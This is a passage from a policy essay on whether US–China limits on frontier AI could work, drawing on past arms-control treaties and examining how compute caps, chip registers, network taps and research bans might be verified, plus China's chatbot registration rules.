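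Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", and they expect AI to fall into it because military and civilian AI can run the same code and AI is spreading into so many areas. They recommend rules on how states use such technologies instead of limits on having them, though they admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, so this is a forecast from the theory, not a finding about AI. Technologies also move between categories. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, but by 1970 its missiles sat in silos and looked nothing like its space launchers. Peaceful and military satellite technology became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite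 weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because the United States could not show the Soviet Union that the Space Shuttle was harmless.

An agreement can also get around the first property by limiting military and civilian uses alike. Coe and Vaynman remark that the great powers of the 1920s could have made armies easier to limit by banning motor vehicles altogether, though this would have ruined their economies. A cap on the largest AI training runs, whoever carries them out, would work the same way. Inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, but both countries would lose the civilian benefits of models above the cap.

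### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It had no inspectors, and a battleship took years to build in an open yard. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships.

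The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but reached no agreement. Conscripts could become soldiers and airliners could become bombers faster than spies could find out. Inspectors might have detected such changes in time, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few military supplies it had and that France would then stop trusting its promise to defend France.

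The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, and the United States scrapped battleships it was already building. Navies shifted some of their effort to cruisers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato* behind screens, and foreign navies underestimated the ship's size and guns for years. The Admiralty had been right that nobody could hide the existence of a battleship, but too confident that spies would notice a large excess in tonnage.

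### Missiles, from SALT to New START

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missile forces and let inspectors check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in how the missiles looked. The superpowers limited silos and submarines because satellites could see them, but did not limit the missiles themselves. Both then fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads kept growing.

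Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because it banned missiles small enough for crews to move at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics objected that this would let Soviet inspectors into even a breakfast cereal plant, and the CIA suggested dropping inspections altogether. The two sides eventually agreed to put a scanner at the gate of one Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a permitted one with an identical first stage. The scanner measured the second stage through the canister, which was enough to tell the missiles apart and revealed little else. The superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

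New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors to nuclear sites while Washington wanted Russia to lose in Ukraine (the Star Tribune's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* covers both events). This is the objection Coe and Vaynman describe, and Russia raised it after admitting inspectors under the treaty for years.

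According to *After New START* (2026), American officials reported that Russia stayed under the treaty's limits until the end, though without visits they could no longer check how many warheads each missile carried. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next* quotes President Trump's response: "if it expires, it expires". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and that Washington never formally replied to the offer.

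Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when he met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. Beijing could object on the same grounds to an AI cap that froze an American lead.

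### Germs and nuclear fuel

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme into the largest in history, with tens of thousands of workers, many of them at nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

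Germs are small, and the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, so spies had little to look for. Inspections might have helped, but even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, primarily to protect its own work on biological defence, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention had probably never wanted such weapons, and the United States had given up its own in 1969. The treaty therefore required no sacrifice from them, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union, the one power that was determined to cheat.

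Nuclear technology poses a similar problem, since a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe think states could tolerate inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not expect them to learn anything about West Germany's wider defences. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

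President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb in 2006. Iraq was a member but could hide much of its nuclear programme until the 1991 Gulf War, because inspectors visited only the sites it declared. Inspections were only part of the reason so few countries built bombs, since alliances and American pressure also held them back. The treaty did very little to limit the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

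### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required countries to cut them by half, and within a few years governments tightened this to a complete phase-out. Members report how much they produce and trade, and the treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money to help them switch. Nearly all production has ended, and the ozone layer is recovering.

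In 2018 scientists found more of one banned CFC in the air than official reports could account for, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Scientists could detect this large violation by measuring the air, without inspecting factories.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the five agreements and the least like arms control. No country could gain a military advantage by cheating, and chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs.

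### What separates the successes from the failures

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases. The table shows how far each agreement met them, with frontier AI in the last row.

| | Few parties | Countable objects | Tolerable inspection | Modest military loss | Substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, five | Yes | None needed | Partly | Cruisers and aircraft |
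| SALT to New START | Yes, two | Yes | Yes, from 1987 | Yes | Partly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | Yes for Washington, no for Moscow | Nuclear weapons, for a few |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, but few could build a bomb | Mostly | Yes | Large for some | Nuclear power and allies' protection |
| Montreal Protocol | No, but few large producers | Yes, by weight | Yes | None | Yes |
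| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | Doubtful | Disputed | Partly |

The clearest differences between the biological convention and the other four agreements are that the other four covered objects that could be counted and relied on inspections that governments would tolerate. The biological convention failed even though both superpowers had a substitute for germ weapons. Having few producers seems to matter more than having few members, since nearly every country belongs to the two most successful treaties. Substitutes make it easier for a government to sign, but they can also shift the race to the substitute, as happened with cruisers.

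The small number of parties is the factor that most favors an agreement on frontier AI, since the United States and China account for most of the activity. This may not last, because latecomers need much less compute than the leaders did.

Chips are far easier to count than better algorithms are to detect. If an agreement limits compute for that reason, developers will put their effort into getting more out of each chip, as the superpowers did with their missiles under SALT I.

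Inspection is probably the hardest condition to meet. A data centre that trains a frontier model also contains the model's weights, the company's methods and, increasingly, some military work. An inspector who copied the weights would obtain what the rival was racing to build, which inspectors counting missile silos could not do. Coe and Vaynman expect closed societies to find inspection harder to accept, because it reveals more that outsiders did not already know. That applies to China's government, but American laboratories are secretive too. The best precedent is the INF scanner, which let inspectors check one fact and revealed very little else. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reported only whether a cluster of chips was carrying out a large training run, if engineers can build one that both sides trust.

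How much military power a state would give up by accepting a cap on AI depends on what its leaders believe about the technology. If they think superintelligence would decide the next war, they would have to rely on inspection for their country's survival, which no successful treaty between great powers has required. The superpowers kept thousands of warheads under every agreement, more than enough to retaliate if the other side cheated. If leaders think nobody could control superintelligence, they would give up very little by not building it.

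CFC producers were able to offer their customers nearly the same refrigerator without CFCs, but there is no obvious substitute for an AI system that does everything better than people. Governments could still keep using the models they already have, and specialised systems could do much of the scientific and military work they want from AI.

Large training runs therefore look more like nuclear fuel production than germ warfare. Outsiders can't easily tell what a training run is for, but the facilities are few and big. AI in everyday use looks much more like biotechnology, and past agreements give little hope of limiting such use by treaty.

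### How far the analogy holds

Five cases are too few to show which of five conditions matters most. They are also the agreements that people remember, which tends to make arms control look more successful than it is. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares a broader set of 22 cases since the First World War. It finds that agreements are more likely to fail when great-power rivals limit their own forces, and also when such rivals delegate nothing to an outside body. In an American–Chinese pact on AI, great-power rivals would be limiting their own forces, and they might also delegate nothing to an outside body.

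Several of the successful agreements followed a shock. The Washington conference met three years after the First World War, the Moscow hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. An AI agreement may likewise have to wait for a disaster, and would then come too late to prevent it. But Vaynman argues that political upheaval can also make agreements more likely. It makes a rival harder to predict, so a government that was sure the other would cheat now sees some chance that it won't. When the INF talks succeeded, Gorbachev was new and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. Both sides wanted extensive inspections because neither trusted the other.

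It is also hard to know whether an agreement restrained anyone. The United States lost nothing by joining the ban on germ weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty suited both superpowers. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else, and they might agree on that without slowing their own AI development. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often seek disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, citing the Nixon administration's work on the 1972 treaty against missile defences.

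Still, some agreements made states give up weapons they wanted. The United States scrapped half-built battleships, and the Soviet Union destroyed modern missiles. These cases also count against Trachtenberg (2025), who argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful limits are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. The superpowers' aims were just as opposed when they signed the INF Treaty. Trachtenberg's argument better explains why such treaties end. The naval treaties and New START ended for political reasons, though the technology had not become harder to check.

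### Is AI too unlike a weapon?

A more basic objection is that arms control works only because weapons are a waste of money, and AI is not a weapon. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the savings from not arming make a deal worth having. Two navies that build fewer battleships are both better off, because battleships earn nothing. But AI makes money and may cure diseases, so a government that stops building it gives up wealth as well as power, and there may be no savings to make a deal worthwhile.

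AI risks are also more scattered than nuclear ones. A handful of states hold nuclear arsenals, in known places and under a chain of command. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, observes that most AI risk is not concentrated or controlled in this way. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models. Yang therefore thinks the Cold War hotline, the usual template for talks between Washington and Beijing, suits only part of the problem.

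Defenders of the comparison can answer that this describes the use of AI, while most proposed caps apply to making frontier models, which still takes enormous data centres. Nuclear power and CFCs also made money, and their treaties dealt with this by restricting as little commerce as possible or by paying for alternatives. An AI agreement could leave every existing model in use and forbid only larger training runs. The two countries would gain a lower risk of catastrophe, which could be worth more than the savings on any fleet.

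This answer is persuasive for the largest training runs over the next few years, provided both governments believe in the catastrophe. It does not address models already in circulation. It also gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, because a run that needs a conspicuous data centre today may later fit in an ordinary one.

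## Whether limits on AI could be checked

An agreement could limit the compute used in a training run, the size of chip clusters, the capabilities of finished models, the research that improves them, or the ways people use them. Governments worry most about capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before a model is trained, and testers can miss some in a finished model. Limits on research or use would also be hard to check, because research leaves few physical traces and a request to a chatbot leaves even fewer.

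Most proposals therefore start with compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, argues that frontier AI requires compute, that inspectors can measure it, and that a few actors control most of it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Supply is becoming somewhat less concentrated, because China has its own chip factories and Google designs its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped enough of Google's chips to match the computing capacity of 2 million Nvidia H100s. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second.

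### A draft treaty

One of the most detailed designs is the treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It puts the United States and China in charge of a council in which each has a veto, and it sorts training runs by size:

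| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the ban allows. Nobody could train another model on that scale, although companies could keep running the models they already have.

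To make these limits enforceable, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and register its location, chip types and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay in private hands where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Governments could also register sites with more than 100,000 chips first and smaller ones later, though this would give a cheater more time to hide the smaller sites.

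Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. On favourable assumptions, that many chips would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But they would take only about 73 days to reach 10^23, the limit on further training of older models, so an owner could break that limit on hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored. This gap matters because anyone can download the weights of some very strong models.

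A compute limit would also become less effective over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year, until even home computers were powerful enough to need checking. Some advances come faster than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth of improvement by itself.

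The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help developers evade inspection. This is its most intrusive rule, and the closest precedents come from nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They concede that it would mean giving up the American lead, going without useful AI and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors.

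### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a different design, Plan A, in July 2026. It tells a story about the years to 2040 in which the two governments delay superintelligence by a decade. The project's forecasters recommend this plan but do not predict it. Their leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

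Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the checks would work. Under the plan, both governments send auditors to the few factories that make AI chips, and the auditors follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Officials trace older chips through sales records and move them into licensed sites. Each country's auditors can enter the other's sites to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Companies can keep developing AI up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. Each government regulates its own companies. Developers publish their training methods so that outsiders can see what they are doing.

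The draft treaty treats any secret run above its threshold as a violation that inspectors must prevent. Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips, provided that a secret project can't overtake everyone else. Astral Codex Ten writes that officials could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which is close to the pessimistic end of Plan A's own range. According to *Additional research for Plan A* and the discussion below it, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate is about 0.5 percent.

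Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. That is small compared with private investment in American AI. The cost of monitoring ends the agreement in Gan's model, but it probably wouldn't if Kokotajlo is right.

In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the monitored ones or is on course to. A co-author gives the proposed deal a 50 percent chance of breaking down or decaying badly within ten years. These are informed guesses, but they come from people who favour the plan.

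Openness would also help secret projects. The same author estimates that a secret project could use 38 percent of the world's AI progress if developers published all their methods, but only 7 percent under strict secrecy. With strict secrecy, however, outside researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the models were safe.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with all those chips. This is the same problem as the shrinking response window in Gan's model, on a much larger scale. To address it, Plan A proposes building the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Their owners could blow them up but not defend them, so both countries would then fall back to roughly the compute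 they had before the new centres were built. This might work strategically, but Congress seems unlikely to pay for it.

### What a hidden site could do

Both designs depend on how much a cheater could achieve with undeclared chips. The time a training run takes is

time = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed that the site actually uses. Suppose s is 10^15 operations a second and u is 40 percent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes them 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, and 10,000 chips finish it in about 29.

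To turn these numbers into a standard for inspectors, we need to know the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equated 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5 percent of that total in April 2026, which implies a total of around 20 million. The last column of the table uses the estimated compute of xAI's Grok 4.

| Hidden chips | Share of 20 million | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
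| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 289 days | 8 years | 396 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days |
| 300,000 | 1.5% | 2 hours | 23 hours | 48 days |

To have at least a year to notice a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, the two governments would have to keep a cheater below about 800 uncounted chips, which means counting 99.996 percent of the world's stock. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the limit is about 40,000 chips, and a count of 99.8 percent is enough. Plan A's 98.5 percent would miss both targets. The targets also get stricter as the stock grows, because the same number of chips becomes a smaller share of it, and Epoch AI estimates that new capacity is doubling every nine months.

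It isn't clear that anyone can count chips to within 0.2 percent. Until April 2026, Epoch AI's total was about 5 percent too high because it had not subtracted some chips belonging to the software company Oracle. Inspectors with serial numbers and access to buildings should do much better than researchers with public data, but 0.2 percent would still be hard to achieve.

The table makes cheating look easier than it would be. Besides the final training run, developers need experiments, data and skilled staff. The chips also have to be close together, with fast connections. An H100 and its share of cooling and other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 300,000 of them would need some 400 megawatts, as much as a large city. To hide the chips, a cheater would probably have to scatter them among smaller sites, where they would be less useful for training.

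Better algorithms make cheating easier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, a run of 10^25 FLOP will achieve after about three and a half years what took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A site with 10,000 hidden chips could then reproduce Grok 4 in a month, though many people would have better models by then. A good chip count could therefore make it hard to overtake the frontier in secret, at least for some years, but it could not show that nobody had crossed a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand chips reach in a month.

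### Which methods are ready

Governments would combine several ways of checking, and these are at very different stages.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Sales and customs records | How many chips exist and where sellers shipped them | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | In use in other fields |
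| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Feasible at once, if governments allow it |
| Recording network traffic and re-running samples | Whether a declared site is training models or only running them | Prototypes on a few racks |
| Chips that report their location | Whether anyone has moved them | Needs development |
| Tamper-resistant monitors on chips | What the chips are computing | Mostly proposed |

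Satellites work best on the largest sites, which matter least for this problem because nobody could hide them anyway. Scher and colleagues think investigators would easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They say it is unclear whether investigators would find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect serious difficulty below 100. A thousand H100s need little more than a megawatt of power, about as much as many ordinary factories use.

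*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could immediately start checking what satellites can't see, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips whose location could be verified remotely would make many of those visits unnecessary, but engineers have not fully developed them. Secure monitors on the chips are further off. The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand a competent state's attempts to defeat them would take two to five years, and it reports no significant progress in the following year.

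Besides counting chips, inspectors would need to find out what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. Chips constantly exchange large updates during training, while a rack doing inference sends out mostly text. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by slowing the connections between racks. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. But researchers have found ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates, so a slow link wouldn't rule out training.

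A stronger check is to rerun some of the computations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices called network taps, which copy the traffic into and out of the server racks. The operator commits to a record of every computation, and inspectors pick some at random and rerun them on computers with no outside connection. If the results match, the operator was probably running the declared model.

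Inspectors would need to re-run only a small share of the records. If k records are false and inspectors re-run a fraction q of all records, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − q)^k. By re-running one record in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified 1,000 records and a better than 99 percent chance if the operator falsified 5,000. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance was enough to deter cheating, and inspectors would reach that once an operator falsified 386 records. However, the formula assumes that every computation passes through a tap, and it does not cover sites that inspectors don't know of.

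So far, technology for checking limits on AI exists only on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot system, which uses taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures. Amodo is also working on ways to prove that a rack's memory holds nothing hidden. In one early test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

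Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years, which looks optimistic. Friedman, a critic of the plan, points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He adds that no system of this kind removes the need for trust, because each government must still accept the other's first declarations, the equipment and whoever settles disputes.

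Governments could start developing verification equipment before they agree on any limits. The American think-tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would not commit either side to limits, and without it a future agreement might have to wait years for engineers to build the equipment.

### Checking a ban on research

An agreement that restricted research would need other kinds of evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might provide it.

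| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, automated searches for banned research |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Security for model weights, algorithms and data |

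Five of the 28 measures, such as educating researchers about the rules, could make violations less likely but would not verify anything by themselves. Several of the others are ready to use. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding informants. It gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to informants and their families.

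Precedent is a weaker guide for inspections on demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

Limits on AI research would be hard to check because the research needs so few chips. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster this small.

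But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to learn which are worth pursuing. Inspectors could then examine every sizeable training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use them on the world's largest clusters. This seems the most useful proposal in the catalogue for anyone who doubts that inspectors can find every small site. It fails only if the cheater also has a large hidden site, which is easier to find than a small one.

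Anyone cheating on the limits would also need skilled staff, who might talk. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If governments made such work a crime, the effort going into it might fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though Scher calls this figure speculative. But the leading companies are trying to automate the work, and a project run mostly by AI systems would need few employees. It would still need hidden chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all.

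The more effective measures are also more disturbing. Software that watches researchers' computers or reviews their papers before publication could help a government suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Scher acknowledges this risk and wants strict safeguards, but an agreement between governments would give them no particular reason to protect researchers from government abuse.

### Smuggled chips

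American export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. An earlier estimate from the think tank CNAS (2025), which covered only 2024, ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000.

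Such wide ranges show how little outsiders know about where the chips went. If the median is right, smugglers have moved more than 3 percent of the world's stock into China, over twice the share that Astral Codex Ten expects officials to miss under Plan A.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. With export controls, one country tries to track chips without the help of the country they end up in. Under an agreement, China would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones, and American inspectors could visit them. Most smuggled chips are presumably in data centres whose owners have no reason to hide them from Beijing. The smuggling shows that sales records and customers' promises are not enough, but it doesn't show that inspectors would fail to find the chips if China let them look.

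On 8 December 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese businessman in a smuggling case that raises doubts about careless inspections. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed American inspectors replicas of servers with Nvidia chips after shipping the real ones to China. If so, inspectors must test that the chips work as well as count the servers.

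Records can expose smuggling, though somewhat late. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three smuggling routes, one of them directly through universities and research institutes. Legal sales are easier to follow. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, and each sale would leave at least a licence application as a record.

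NIPP (2026), an American defence think-tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In its view, American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This is a good argument against any agreement that leaves each country to police itself, but a weaker one against Plan A, which assumes that both sides will cheat if they can. Still, a secret American project, unlike a Chinese one, would face a free press and independent courts. Whistleblowers, one of the few verification methods ready now, would therefore probably reveal more to Beijing about American projects than to Washington about Chinese ones.

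### What a chip count would miss

Even a perfect register of chips would not cover open-weight models already in circulation. The draft treaty tries only to prevent large amounts of further training on them, but a strong open model could also help with banned research. Inspectors could restrict monitored chips to approved models, but they would need reliable proof of which model each chip is running. Copy protection on films and software, the closest precedent, has a poor record.

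Copying from a rival's model is another way around a cap. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, as the White House alleged, Anthropic's chips were answering questions as they do for any customer, which would not have looked like training. Under an agreement, a cheater could collect answers from a monitored model and train on them at a hidden site. Automated filters might recognise suspicious patterns of questions, but nearly every provider of strong models would have to use them. Plan A largely does not try to prevent such copying of methods, since it would publish them anyway, and relies on keeping weights and chips secure.

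Limits on military use would be especially hard to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches for many kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. Chatbots are also difficult to check because an army can use the same model as a civilian business, on the same chips, either to summarise a maintenance manual or to choose targets. Network taps could confirm which model a military data centre was running, but inspectors would have to read the prompts to learn what it was being used for, and no military is likely to show those to a rival.

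## What existing binding rules on chatbots cover

Much of the equipment for checking an AI treaty is still at the prototype stage, but governments have regulated chatbots since 2023. China requires companies to register a chatbot before releasing it to the public, the European Union can fine a developer or restrict its model, and California makes the largest developers publish safety plans. None of these laws was written to stop an arms race, but they are the best available evidence of how regulation affects companies that are rushing to develop AI.

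### China's registration system

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other agencies in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Most of the duties concern content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They must train on lawfully obtained data and label certain kinds of generated material. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

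A service that could shape public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the regulator. This is formally a registration, but companies treat it as permission to launch. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard from February 2024 shows what officials look for. Providers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a chatbot's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks involve political content, discrimination, business misconduct or personal rights, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking.

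The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally or sell it only abroad without registering it under these rules. The Measures also don't cover an army's private system, because it isn't a public service. Other articles in the Measures encourage Chinese companies to develop their own algorithms and chips.

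The regulator's first draft, in April 2023, had no explicit exemption for research. It also required generated content to be "true and accurate" and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version dropped the deadline and required only effective measures to improve accuracy. Fear of falling behind the United States may have been one reason for the change, but Chinese officials were also worried about a weak economy that summer, and the texts don't show which concern mattered more.

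### How long Ernie Bot waited

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, the same day several other Chinese companies opened their chatbots. Regulation can have delayed Baidu by at most those 168 days, and probably delayed it by less, because the product wasn't ready in March.

As a rough comparison, Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and dropped the waiting list 93 days later, on 10 May, without needing a licence. If Baidu would otherwise have taken as long, the Chinese rules delayed Ernie Bot by about 75 days. The comparison covers only one pair of companies, and Baidu may have needed more time than Google for technical reasons.

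| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot and admits invited testers |
| 11 April | The regulator publishes draft rules |
| 27 June | Baidu announces a stronger model, Ernie 3.5 |
| 15 August | The final rules take effect |
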